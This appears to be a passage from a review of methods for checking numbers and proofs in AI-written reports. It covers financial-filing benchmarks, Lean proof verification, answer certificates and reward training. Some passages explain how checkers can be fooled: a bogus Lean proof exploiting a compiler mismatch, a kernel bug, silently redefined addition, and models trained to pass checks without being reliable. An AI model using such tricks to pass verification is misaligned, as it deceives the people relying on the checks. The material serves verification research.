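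Software that prints the same ledger every time is almost certain to score high. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and therefore emphasize the gap between its score and the template's. But that gap also follows largely from the design, since only the template lets the model choose what to print. Their tests of partial versions are more useful because they show which components matter.

| Version | Same numbers, imaging | Same numbers, trials | Overconfident sentences per imaging report |
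|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 61.1% | 79.5% | 2.25 |
| Fixed claims, model writes the numbers | 85.0% | 90.3% | 1.60 |
| Fixed claims, software writes the numbers | 98.0% | 100% | 1.40 |
| Full system, with auditor and controller | 98.5% | 100% | 0.75 |

On the imaging reports, giving the model a fixed list of claims accounts for about 24 of the 37 points, even though the model still wrote the numbers itself. The auditor and controller barely affect the numbers but cut overconfident sentences by nearly half. Some remain because the limits on the linking passages are only instructions to the model. A program could at least search the finished report for the forbidden phrases and reject it if any appear.

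### Stable reports can still be wrong

A program that always printed "obesity alters 10,041 brain connections" would score 100% for reproducibility even if that were false. Fan and colleagues recognize this problem and use separate measures for correctness.

In one of these, a reviewer read 840 summaries of 30 clinical trials, without knowing which method had produced each one, and checked whether they gave the direction of the result correctly. Among the summaries with a clear direction, the template reversed 14.3% and a model writing freely reversed 12.0%. Claim-locked reporting reversed none of its 116, and another 4 were unclear. The models had been given the correct direction, so the baselines' reversals contradicted their input. The test shows that claim-locked reporting reliably copies a known direction. In real use, a person or program must first work out the direction from the trial,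 and the renderer would copy any mistake they made. All 30 trials also found a significant increase or decrease, so the test doesn't cover the many trials that find no clear effect.

Four reviewers also counted problems in the imaging reports, again without knowing which method had produced each one. They found an average of 0.60 overconfident statements per report with claim-locked reporting, 1.85 with the template and 2.55 with free writing. For unsupported content, the averages were 0.53, 2.33 and 1.65, in the same order. All the reviewers belonged to the research team, so an outside replication would be useful.

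Automatic measures were less reliable. A program that flagged numbers missing from the evidence raised 181 flags on the claim-locked trial summaries and 89 on the template's, but when the researchers inspected the flags by hand, they found that all 181 were harmless. Most were details about the trial that lay outside the passage used for checking. The template's 89 flags included 20 invented results, and the 213 flags on free writing included 47.

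FActScore, Min and colleagues' measure for checking finished text, also scored some summaries wrongly. It gave a perfect score to one that reversed the result of a drug trial, apparently because the summary reused numbers from the source. It gave zero to a correct claim-locked summary of a rise from 2.77 to 5.76, because the source didn't describe the rise in similar words. Claim-locked reporting ranked last of seven methods on this measure.

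The method used fewer tokens and less time than the alternatives. With one of the two models, an imaging report took a median of 77 seconds, compared with 112 for free writing and 295 for a system that writes a draft and then corrects it. The main drawback is that experts must first define the permitted claims and the risk rules for each field, and the system can't report a finding that nobody anticipated. The ledger may also contain a model's judgments. In the imaging study, a language model helped rate how well the literature supported certain claims, and the software then treated those ratings as fixed.

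### Ratios, totals and other computed numbers

Solatorio leaves computed numbers to future work, but reports contain many of them. For example, the 99.9% in the obesity ledger is rounded from (10,041 − 8) / 10,041 = 0.9992. No single record contains this figure, so a checker needs the identifiers of both inputs, the formula and the number of decimals to display. It can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with the reported figure.

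Calculations have to use the stored values, because rounded ones can give a different answer. Suppose two records hold 2.44 and 1.56, and a report prints them as 2.4 and 1.6. Their ratio rounds to 1.6, but a reader who divides the printed numbers gets 1.5 and may think the report is wrong.

Researchers were recomputing published results long before language models began writing them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe statcheck, a program that recalculated about 250,000 p-values (a measure of statistical significance) from the test results printed with them. About half of the papers it checked had at least one inconsistency. Another test, GRIM, detects impossible averages. If 20 people answer in whole numbers, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can't be 3.47. These tests need only the printed paper, but they can't show that a consistent number came from the right data.

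With SymGen, the model can write a calculation as a formula over fields, and the parser computes it, which makes the calculation repeatable. For example, the model can write a half-time score as the sum of two quarter scores. On school mathematics problems altered to contain very large numbers, GPT-4 solved 75% when it wrote formulas and 64% when it did the arithmetic in prose.

*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that writes research papers in which each number links to a note with its formula and an explanation. The note links to the table that supplied the inputs, the table to an output file, and the file to the code that produced it. In a test on two public datasets, the tables in all ten papers matched the analysis, but two of the papers were seriously wrong. One relied on a faulty analysis,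 and the other misinterpreted a correct one in its text. The links can help a reader find the code behind a number, but the reader must still judge whether that code is correct.

Repeating a calculation shows that the arithmetic is right, but the formula may still be wrong. If a model divides profit by the wrong year's revenue and supplies that formula as evidence, a checker that repeats the calculation will get the same wrong result. The checker therefore needs a formula from a source other than the model's answer.

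In *VeriFin*, Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026) built such a checker for questions about US company filings. These filings come with XBRL data, which labels each number with its concept, company, period and unit. A language model proposes the quantities and formula needed to answer a question. Software then looks for the formula in the question, in the filing's rules for adding up its accounts, in a list of standard financial definitions, or in the filing's text. If it finds no clear formula or can't locate an input, it declines to give a verdict. Otherwise it computes the answer from the filed values and allows a difference of up to half a unit in the filing's last digit.

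For example, to check an answer about Apple's operating expenses in fiscal 2025, the system adds research and development ($34,550 million) to selling and administrative costs ($27,601 million) to get the correct answer, $62,151 million. The filing is in whole millions, so the permitted difference is $0.5 million. Taken literally, this rule rejects "$62.15 billion", which most readers would accept. Basing the permitted difference on the precision of the answer instead, as in the corrected rounding rule for PCN, would avoid that false flag.

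VeriFin accepted no wrong answers in any of its tests. The most demanding test used answers to 600 questions from Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model that got many of them wrong. VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and none of the 231 wrong ones it decided on, while a model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones. But VeriFin rejected 63 correct answers, about one in six. In one such error, it checked a correct figure for 2025 against data for 2026.

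That test suited VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same accounting rules it uses. On 403 questions from an existing collection, VeriFin gave no verdict on 80 of GPT-5.5's answers and rejected 28 correct ones. It accepted 282 correct answers and no wrong ones. It is therefore a good filter for numbers before they enter a spreadsheet, provided a person reviews what it rejects.

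Another option is to compute a number twice in different ways. *From Question-First to Analyst-First* (2026) describes a business reporting system that admits a figure only if a separate database query gives a result within 1% of it. The margin allows for small rounding differences but still catches a wrong column or a confusion of thousands with millions. It is too wide for official statistics, since it would let 5.69% pass as 5.65%. If the same model writes both queries, it may also make the same mistake in each.

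*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) illustrates how far a repeated calculation can be trusted. AI agents and people stored 46 measured or computed values in the notebook, each linked to its data file, and an automatic check found that none had changed. The researchers then recalculated the values from the raw files without using the notebook's own routines and confirmed 44 to high precision. The other two depended on how the analysis divided the data into segments, and the new results agreed only to within a factor of ten.

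## Company filings: correct numbers attached to the wrong thing

In October 2026, Zhu and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra how many shares of the video game company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. The model answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of a single firm in the group. Three Point72 firms together reported 2,854,645 shares.

A program that searched the filing for "256" would accept the answer. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of error "right number, wrong account", and their benchmark, NumTrace, measures how often AI agents make it. The agent copies a number correctly but attaches it to the wrong entity, accounting concept (such as net income), period, unit or scope.

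### What an XBRL tag records

For financial statements, most of these labels already exist in machine-readable form. Since 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to tag their figures in XBRL, the eXtensible Business Reporting Language. XBRL International's *XBRL Essentials* gives the example of a company called Acme Inc. that made a profit of $10 million in 2013. The tagged fact has the value 10 million, the concept "profit", the unit dollars, the period 2013 and the entity Acme Inc. Extra labels, called dimensions, can split a figure by region or business line. In newer filings the tags are embedded in the readable report, so a program can look up a number's labels directly from the number in the text.

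Concepts come from a shared dictionary, which keeps similar items apart. In ExxonMobil's 2024 annual report, for example, long-term debt due within one year ($4,892 million) has a different tag from total debt due within one year ($4,955 million), which also includes $63 million of bank loans.

Companies can also invent their own tags when the dictionary has none that fits. The SEC's public data service, described in *EDGAR Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, leaves out figures with these custom tags and figures that cover only part of a company. A checker that relies on the service therefore can't look up the revenue of one division.

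Tags can be wrong too. An SEC staff notice carried by XBRL US (2025) describes a company whose public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors, was $78 million in its report but $78 in the tagged data.

### Why holdings reports need more rules

Investment managers who control at least $100 million of US-listed securities report their positions every quarter on Form 13F. The SEC's XBRL service doesn't cover this form. Each row of the form's table lists a security, a value and a number of shares, but the rules needed to interpret those numbers aren't printed beside them. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) sets out the main ones.

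The unit depends on the filing date. Managers reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since then, so a 2023 correction to a March 2022 report is in dollars.

An amendment is either a restatement, which replaces the original report, or an amendment for new holdings, which adds rows to it. A program that confuses the two will either count positions twice or lose most of them.

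Group totals are the hardest. A bank holding company that files on behalf of its trust subsidiary, for example, assigns the subsidiary a number on the summary page and enters that number in Column 7, beside the shares the two firms manage together. Other groups file several reports that refer to one another. To get a group's total, a program has to follow these references and add up the rows that count toward it.

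NumTrace also covers a third kind of disclosure, the table in which companies list the deferred pay they owe their executives. These tables have no XBRL tags either. A company may run several pay plans, so an agent has to match each balance to the right plan, person and year. The company may also leave out a column that would be empty, in which case the correct answer is that it reported nothing.

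### 540 questions and three verdicts

The benchmark has 120 questions on financial statements, 200 on deferred pay and 220 on holdings. They cover 30 large companies and 30 investment managers. All the evidence comes from a frozen set of 2,163 documents, so later amendments can't change the answers.

Code extracted the reference answers according to 216 written rules. Only 22 follow official instructions. The other 194 are the researchers' own choices, and a different reasonable choice would change some answers. A programmer who had not seen the code wrote a new version from the written rules and got the same result for 443 of 444 sampled values. So the code follows the rules, but this test can't show that the rules are a correct way to interpret the filings.

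Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each model wrote search queries, quoted the lines it needed, chose a scale and a formula for each number, and then wrote a short report with citations. Software ran the searches and the arithmetic. The models saw plain text without tags and had no access to the web.

A checking program then gave each number in the report three verdicts:

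- Value: the digits match the cited source at the rounding the report uses. For a calculation, the inputs must match their sources and the formula must give the stated result.
- Binding: the number has the right entity, concept, period, unit and scope.
- Support: the source is official and current, and backs both the number and its binding.

The value check ignores plus and minus signs and factors of a thousand, so a mistake of scale counts as a binding error. These are real failures from the test, and all of them passed on value:

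| Wrong field | What the agent reported | What the number was |
|---|---|---|
| Entity and scope | 256 Take-Two shares for the Point72 group | One firm's holding (group total 2,854,645) |
| Concept | $4,892 million for ExxonMobil's debt due within one year | The long-term part only (total $4,955 million) |
| Period | $7,832 million for the part of Microsoft's long-term debt due within a year, at the end of fiscal 2026 | A first-quarter figure (year-end $9,227 million) |
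| Unit | $0.54 million in JPMorgan's deferred pay table | $542 |

The ExxonMobil case shows that a binding failure can be a true statement. GPT-6 Astra used the same $4,892 million, rounded, and correctly described it as "long-term debt due within one year". The checker failed the claim because the question was about all debt due within a year, so a reader who wants an answer is still badly served. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar point about calculations, where correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs counts as a concept error. Concept errors make up 64% of right-number, wrong-account errors, so an unknown share of the total consists of true sentences that answer a different question.

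### The error rate

The rate is the share of scored claims that pass on value and fail on binding. With *N* scored claims, let $V_i$ be 1 if claim *i* passes the value check and 0 if it fails, and let $B_i$ be the same for binding. Then

$$r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\,(1-B_i).$$

The two overall pass rates are not enough to work this out. Imagine two agents that each make 100 claims and score 90% on value and 90% on binding. The first gets ten values wrong and ten other bindings wrong, so its error rate is 10%. The second gets both wrong on the same ten claims, so its rate is 0%. In general, if *a* is the value pass rate and *b* the binding pass rate,

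$$\max(0,\,a-b)\le r\le\min(a,\,1-b).$$

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99.0% on value and 93.8% on binding, so between 5.2% and 6.2% of its claims must have passed on value but failed on binding. The actual rate was 6.2%, the highest possible, because every claim that failed on binding had passed on value. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 5.3%, also the highest possible given its scores, and DeepSeek's was 14.9%.

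### Results by filing type

| Filing type | Claude: value | Claude: binding | GPT: value | GPT: binding | DeepSeek: value | DeepSeek: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | 98.5% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| Deferred pay | 100.0% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 93.7% |
| Holdings reports | 97.9% | 81.8% | 97.7% | 82.7% | 92.9% | 65.4% |
| All | 99.0% | 93.8% | 98.8% | 94.7% | 95.2% | 84.6% |

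Across the three agents, 403 claims failed on binding, and 394 of them had passed on value. A check that only looks for the number in the cited source would have caught just the other nine. A looser check that searched the whole document for the digits would have done no better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found the same weakness in research papers written by agents.

The good results on financial statements aren't evidence that XBRL tags help, because the agents never saw the tags. All three agents also had slightly higher binding rates on deferred pay, which has no tags. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether tags would help. XBRL International, which promotes the standard, cites a report in which models made far fewer errors with structured data than with PDFs.

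Some errors on holdings reports began with the search. In a separate trial with standard queries, the search tool found all the necessary passages for 57% of the questions, but for only 10% of those about a manager's three largest positions. An agent whose search misses the largest position may report the second largest instead. In one such case, DeepSeek correctly calculated the change in Jefferies' holding of Alphabet shares, but Jefferies' largest position was a fund that DeepSeek had left out.

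### One firm's shares for a whole group

Sixty questions were about group totals like Point72's. Claims about these totals passed the value check about 91% of the time, but they passed the binding check only 48.5% of the time for Claude, 43.0% for DeepSeek and 41.9% for GPT. When the question was about one manager's position on the same form, claims passed the binding check between 87.8% and 100% of the time.

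The usual mistake was to report one firm's holding as its group's total. Claude, for example, gave Jennison Associates' 23,240,649 Broadcom shares as the holding of the Prudential group, which actually held 28,526,203. Questions about groups made up 11% of the benchmark and produced 172 of the 394 errors in which a correct number was attached to the wrong account. In half of those 172, the number was exactly one firm's holding.

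Without the group questions, binding on holdings reports rises to about 92% for Claude and 94% for GPT, but only to 73% for DeepSeek, which also did badly on the lists of largest positions. So the group questions account for most of the two stronger agents' weakness on this form.

The group figures come from only nine groups, so Claude's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 68%. The figures also probably overstate accuracy. A financial analyst reviewed 14 group claims that the checker had passed on binding and judged 11 wrong. Of 59 that the checker had failed, the analyst judged only one correct. If those proportions held for all 310 scored group claims, only about one in ten would be right, though 14 claims is a small sample for that estimate.

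### Refusals and unscored claims

The pass rates cover only claims that an agent made and the checker could score. Claude declined to answer 17.4% of the items in the questions, GPT 17.8%, and DeepSeek 3.3%. Some refusals were correct because the company had reported nothing. Others may have helped an agent avoid an error that DeepSeek made by answering.

The checker also left many claims unscored, mostly because the cited passage contained no number that the researchers had linked to a labelled fact. This affected 36.8% of Claude's claims, 20.8% of DeepSeek's and 4.3% of GPT's. On holdings reports, the checker scored only 423 of Claude's 894 claims, so Claude's 81.8% covers less than half of its claims there. For these reasons, Zhu and colleagues don't rank the agents.

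### The checker's own mistakes

When the researchers inspected 224 of Claude's apparent failures, they found that errors in the first version of the checker had caused 172 of them. For example, it misread time periods written in ordinary words and treated refusals as missing answers. After the researchers fixed the 18 kinds of error they found, Claude's binding pass rate rose from 70.8% to 93.8% on exactly the same answers. In a new sample of 78 failures, checker errors caused only two.

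The first error rate for Claude's bindings, more than a quarter, was too high. The corrected rate may be slightly too low, because the researchers tuned the checker on Claude's answers. They froze the checker before applying it to the other two agents.

The analyst, who had seven years' experience in equity research, compared each of 360 claims with the original filing. Half of the claims had passed every check.

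| Checker's verdict | Claims reviewed | Analyst disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on binding | 225 | 21 |
| Failed on binding | 135 | 25 |
| Passed on value | 329 | 1 |
| Failed on value | 31 | 26 |

When the results are weighted to represent all scored claims, about 5% of the checker's passes on binding were wrong, as were about 20% of its rejections. The overall binding rate was 88.0% by the analyst's judgment and 90.6% by the checker's. Of the top two agents, the checker put GPT slightly ahead of Claude, while the analyst put Claude ahead, 94.4% to 89.7%, but there were too few claims to be sure of either order. The analyst had seen verdicts from two language models before judging, which may have influenced some decisions.

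The last row of the table shows that nearly all the claims that failed the value check were correct, so the agents copied and calculated accurately about 99.7% of the time. When agents are this good at copying, a value check will find almost no real errors, and most of its alarms will be false.

### Checking a number before anyone sees it

Comparing an answer with a reference answer doesn't catch every error. Of the errors that had a numerical reference answer, 337 involved a number that differed from the reference and 37 involved one that matched it. In one of the 37, an agent took Apple's 50% limit on deferred salary from the wrong year's document, but the answer was still correct because the limit was the same in both years.

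In ordinary use there is no reference answer, so a checker has to determine both what the cited number is and what the answer presents it as. For financial statements, XBRL tags can identify the number. For Form 13F, someone has to write the filing rules as code. Determining what the answer presents the number as is harder, because it depends on the sentence and the user's question. NumTrace's checker avoids part of this problem by often taking the concept and scope from the benchmark's description of the question. It reads the entity, period and scale from the agent's text.

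A live system could require the agent to write all five labels beside each number, and code could then compare the labels with the source. This would go further than Proof-Carrying Numbers, whose matching rules compare only values. The labels might still disagree with the sentence or with what the user wanted, so the system should show them to the user.

Three systems from 2026 try to do part of the work of checking that a number is attached to the right thing. VeriFin, the checker by Hall and colleagues, matches concept, period and unit but has no label for scope, and its tests didn't include Form 13F. It also attaches some numbers to the wrong thing itself. In one case it rejected a correct answer because it had treated the net value of a company's property and equipment as the gross value.

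*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits an answer into single claims and compares the value, unit, period and entity of each numerical claim with the cells of a table. For ratios and other computed figures, the software picks one of 47 formula templates and repeats the calculation. A trained classifier then gives one verdict for the whole claim, so a user can't tell a wrong digit from a wrong year. In tests, 92.7% of FinGround's flags were correct, and it caught 90.2% of the errors. It caught only 71.4% when the wrong number was within 5% of the right one. ExxonMobil's two debt figures fall within that range, since they differ by just over 1%. About half of the false flags involved hedged wording such as "approximately", and nearly a third involved figures that a company had later restated.

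*FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three, has a language model propose the labels for each number and back them with a verbatim quote. Code discards a quote that isn't in the evidence or doesn't contain the number, and fixed rules then accept the answer, reject it or decline to decide. On simple questions about tagged statements, 99.8% of the answers it accepted were correct. On 357 longer answers written by agents, it accepted 69 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, and rejected 65 correct ones, so an analyst who relied on it would have to recheck almost as many correct answers as it accepted. The quote test can't show that the model read the period or unit correctly, and Guan and colleagues didn't measure how often the model got them wrong.

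A more direct solution for group holdings is to run code whenever a user asks for a group total and give the model only the result to report, much as claim-locked reporting does with its ledger. The code behind NumTrace's reference answers already applies the rules on units, amendments and groups. This approach would work only for the kinds of questions someone has programmed, and it would repeat the filers' mistakes. The SEC warns managers that its acceptance message confirms that it received a report, not that the report is accurate. In 13 cases in the NumTrace data, the unit that the rules prescribe for a manager's quarterly report conflicts with the unit that share prices imply. The reference answers follow the rules, so some of those dollar values are probably wrong by a factor of a thousand.

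## Mathematical claims with machine-checked proofs

Anyone making a mathematical claim can write the whole proof in a formal language, and a program can then check every step. The AI-written proofs described here use Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

### A statement, a proof and a kernel

This is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
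```

Everything before `:=` is the statement, which means that if *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold. The rest is the proof. In it, `h` is the assumption that both hold. Its second half, `h.2`, proves *q*, its first half, `h.1`, proves *p*, and the brackets join them in the new order. Lean would reject `⟨h.1, h.2⟩` because it puts a proof of *p* where the statement requires a proof of *q*.

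Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel, which applies fixed rules to the finished proof regardless of where it came from. A language model's wrong guesses therefore do no harm. Necula's proof-carrying code handles untrusted programs similarly, by checking a proof supplied with each program.

### What a reader still has to inspect

The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Four other things can go wrong.

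| Item | Possible fault | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | The word `sorry` fills a gap in the proof | Lean reports it in the list of axioms |
| Axioms | The proof relies on an extra assumption | Lean lists every axiom the proof uses |
| Definitions | A term in the statement doesn't have its usual meaning | Read them and test them on known cases |
| Statement | It differs from the theorem in the prose | Read both and compare |

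Most Lean proofs use at most three standard axioms, which Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, also relies on. A fourth axiom is a warning sign. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean accepted. It exploited a text-handling function whose compiled code gave a different result from its logical definition, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved. But the proof's list of axioms had a fourth entry, which showed that the proof relied on the compiler as well as the kernel.

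The kernel can have bugs too. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one, fixed in July, that let a malicious program prove any statement. Checking proofs with a second kernel makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out. An independent kernel called nanoda didn't have the Lean bug, but Ramana Kumar, who discovered that bug, showed that a single proof could exploit it together with a separate bug in nanoda.

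A wrong definition is harder to notice because nothing in Lean reports it. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and asserts that every even number from 4 upward is the sum of two primes. In Lean, `d ∣ p` means that *d* divides *p*. Suppose someone writes this:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop :=
  p ≥ 2 ∧ ∀ d, 1 < d → d < p → ¬ (p ∣ d)

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : n ≥ 4) (even : 2 ∣ n) :
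  ∃ p q, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime q ∧ p + q = n
```

The definition should end in `d ∣ p`, so that no number between 1 and *p* divides *p*. The author swapped the two letters, so the condition now requires that *p* not divide any smaller number above 1. That is always true, because no number divides a smaller positive number, and every number from 2 upward counts as prime, including 9.

The proof is now trivial, because *n* is always 2 + (*n* − 2). For 100, the two "primes" are 2 and 98. The kernel would correctly accept this proof, and the list of axioms would contain nothing suspicious. A simple test is to try to prove that 9 is not prime under this definition, which exposes the mistake because no such proof exists.

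Some mistakes make a formal statement false instead of too easy to prove. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and nobody can prove it. A finished proof is therefore good evidence against errors that make a statement false, but no evidence against errors that make it too easy to prove.

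Someone can also change a definition on purpose. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) redefined addition as multiplication inside a file. Lean then accepted "1 + 0 = 0", and the standard checks did not flag the change. A newer tool, comparator, guards against this by comparing the proved statement with one in a separate reference file, which someone still has to read.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

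Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ for any whole number $n$ above 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents spent eleven days in August 2026 writing a version of the proof that Lean could check. That version has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

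In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab helped build (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me arranges the theorems in a tree. An agent can prove a theorem by assuming the statements below it, even if no one has proved them yet, so dozens of agents can work at once.

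The drawback is that agents may build on a statement that turns out to be false, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone tried to prove it. On the last morning, one reviewer approved a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only reasoned about.

Because Prove2Me checks each proof separately, the team then rebuilt everything as one Lean project. The build would have failed if the project contained a `sorry` or a fourth axiom. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the result.

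The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem was easy to match to the informal one because it is one line long and needs only whole-number arithmetic. A person wrote that line, and Comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the statement in a reference file that uses only Mathlib's definitions. The project also derives Mathlib's own version of the theorem. The agents' thousands of other definitions can't weaken the result, since none of them appears in the final statement. They do limit what else the project proves, because its versions of several famous theorems, including Ribet's, cover only the cases needed for Fermat's. The project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

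Buzzard also compiled the code, which required a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he checked for cheating by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He inspected the roughly 100 flagged lines, which only defined a convenience for writing proofs.

### A longer statement: the finite simple groups

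A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all other finite groups. The classification theorem lists them all: two basic families, sixteen families of Lie type, and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that company staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce a 43.1-million-line Lean proof. The agents started from a plan of the argument. The project page by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, counts 715 papers and books. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published proof, but 34 departures from the literature were noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group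 Theorem, for which the Lean proof uses a different argument.

The formal statement is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem because it includes the definition of every group on the list. Most of the sporadic groups aren't yet in Mathlib. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of relevant AI-written definitions, and in November he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

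That evidence is strong against a definition that describes the wrong sporadic group, because the real group would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the proof would have failed. But a definition loose enough to let in extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof's success doesn't rule out that error.

Independent definitions would help with both. Höhn's *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) separately builds eight of the families and fifteen of the sporadic groups, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. Someone could now try to prove that Axiom's version of each of these groups has the same structure as Höhn's. The fifteen do not include the Monster, the largest sporadic group.

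### OpenAI's October proofs

The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, implies that even very intense focusing of waves lasts only briefly. OpenAI's proof of it settled an open question, which the other two projects did not. Yang Liang (2026) reports in the Chinese outlet DoNews that OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October and that a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI published both, so anyone can compare the Lean statement with the conjecture. Yang describes no independent comparison. A reader could check, for example, that the Lean version covers every dimension, because a proof for only some would be a weaker theorem.

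The comparison matters because Lean code published with a paper may prove something other than the paper's main theorem. On 6 October, OpenAI had announced a much larger release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Buzzard counts 722 papers in it, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "Lean code included" could easily have assumed that it did. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

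Publishers can make it easier to compare Lean statements with their sources. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* links each piece of Lean code to the passage it formalizes in a standard algebraic geometry reference. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* shows source and Lean statements side by side, with a warning that a person still has to verify that they match.

### Certificates for a model's other outputs

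Most of what an AI system writes has no formal statement to prove. Koomullil's Lean certificates instead cover calculations made on a model's output. The most relevant one decides whether an answer has enough support in the retrieved documents to be shown:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims, each with a weight.
2. A model judge scores how strongly each retrieved passage supports or contradicts each claim.
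3. Code uses fixed thresholds to label each claim supported, contradicted, contested (both) or unknown (neither).
4. The system shows the answer only if

$$W^+\ge\theta_e\quad\text{and}\quad W^-+W^\pm\le\theta_r.$$

Here $W^+$, $W^-$ and $W^\pm$ are the shares of the total weight that are supported, contradicted and contested, and $\theta_e$ and $\theta_r$ are limits set in advance.

Suppose an answer about a drug makes 20 equally weighted claims. The sources support 19 of them, but the drug's label contradicts the claim that the patient's kidneys work well enough to take it. The supported share, $W^+$, is then 95%, and the contradicted share, $W^-$, is 5%. If the system requires $W^+$ to be at least 90% and $W^-$ to be at most 2%, it blocks the answer, whereas a check that counted only support would pass it.

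Suppose the model judge misreads the label and scores the last claim as supported. $W^+$ becomes 100%, the system shows the answer, and the certificate is still valid. Lean has proved that the system applied the rule correctly to the scores, but Koomullil lists the accuracy of the scores among the assumptions.

| Certificate | What Lean proves | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Support in documents | The system showed the answer only if the scores met the limits | A model split the answer correctly and judged each passage correctly |
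| Stability under rewording | The numbers that represent a text for search move no more than a stated amount across a list of rewordings | The rewordings on the list keep the meaning |
| Agent actions | Each action meets its written conditions | The conditions cover everything unsafe |

Human labels are the main evidence for the assumptions about models. Koomullil asks operators to compare the judge with expert labels from their own field every month and whenever they change the judge or the documents. If the experts mislabel the test cases, the operator may trust a bad judge, and no certificate will show the labeling error.

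In a test on questions from HotpotQA, a public benchmark, the document check caught every contradiction that Koomullil had planted and wrongly blocked 6.4% of answers. A simpler check based on text similarity had to wrongly block 26.6% to catch them all. Performance in real use could be worse, because Koomullil revised the hypotheses over several versions before this test and planted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones.

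The test of agent actions shows most clearly how little a valid proof may guarantee outside mathematics. The Lean proofs for these certificates use no axioms, not even the standard three. Yet the system blocked only 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil planted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden patterns. The rest got through because they met every condition that a person had thought to write down. The system's log showed which conditions needed extending.

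## Training models to produce claims that pass a check

A check can also serve as a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the score comes from a check on quotes or facts, the model gets better at passing that check. It becomes more reliable only if the check is hard to pass without being reliable.

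### GopherCite learns from human raters

GopherCite, the DeepMind model in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, dates from 2022. It answers a question with a short claim and a verbatim quote from a web page. Menick and colleagues trained it in a loop:

1. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to write answers with quotes. Paid raters picked out the good ones, and about 5,000 examples became the first training set.
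2. Gopher trained briefly to imitate those examples.
3. Raters compared pairs of new answers. They marked whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable reply) and supported (the quote alone was enough to show that the whole answer was true), and chose the one they preferred.
4. A smaller model, called the reward model, learned from about 33,000 such pairs to predict the raters' choices.
5. Gopher trained by reinforcement learning to score well with the reward model, and the loop began again with its new answers.

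To answer a question, GopherCite passes it to Google Search, writes up to 64 candidate answers and shows the one that the reward model scores highest. Selecting answers this way had a larger effect than reinforcement learning. On 115 factual questions, raters found 50.4% of the imitation-trained model's first answers both plausible and supported. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60.9%, while picking the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model raised it to 80.0%. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, the best version scored 66.9%.

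Menick and colleagues also tested Gopher without extra training, restricting it to source text while it was quoting. Every quote was verbatim, but raters accepted only 20.7% of its explanations. A reward based on verbatim matching alone would have given every explanation the maximum score.

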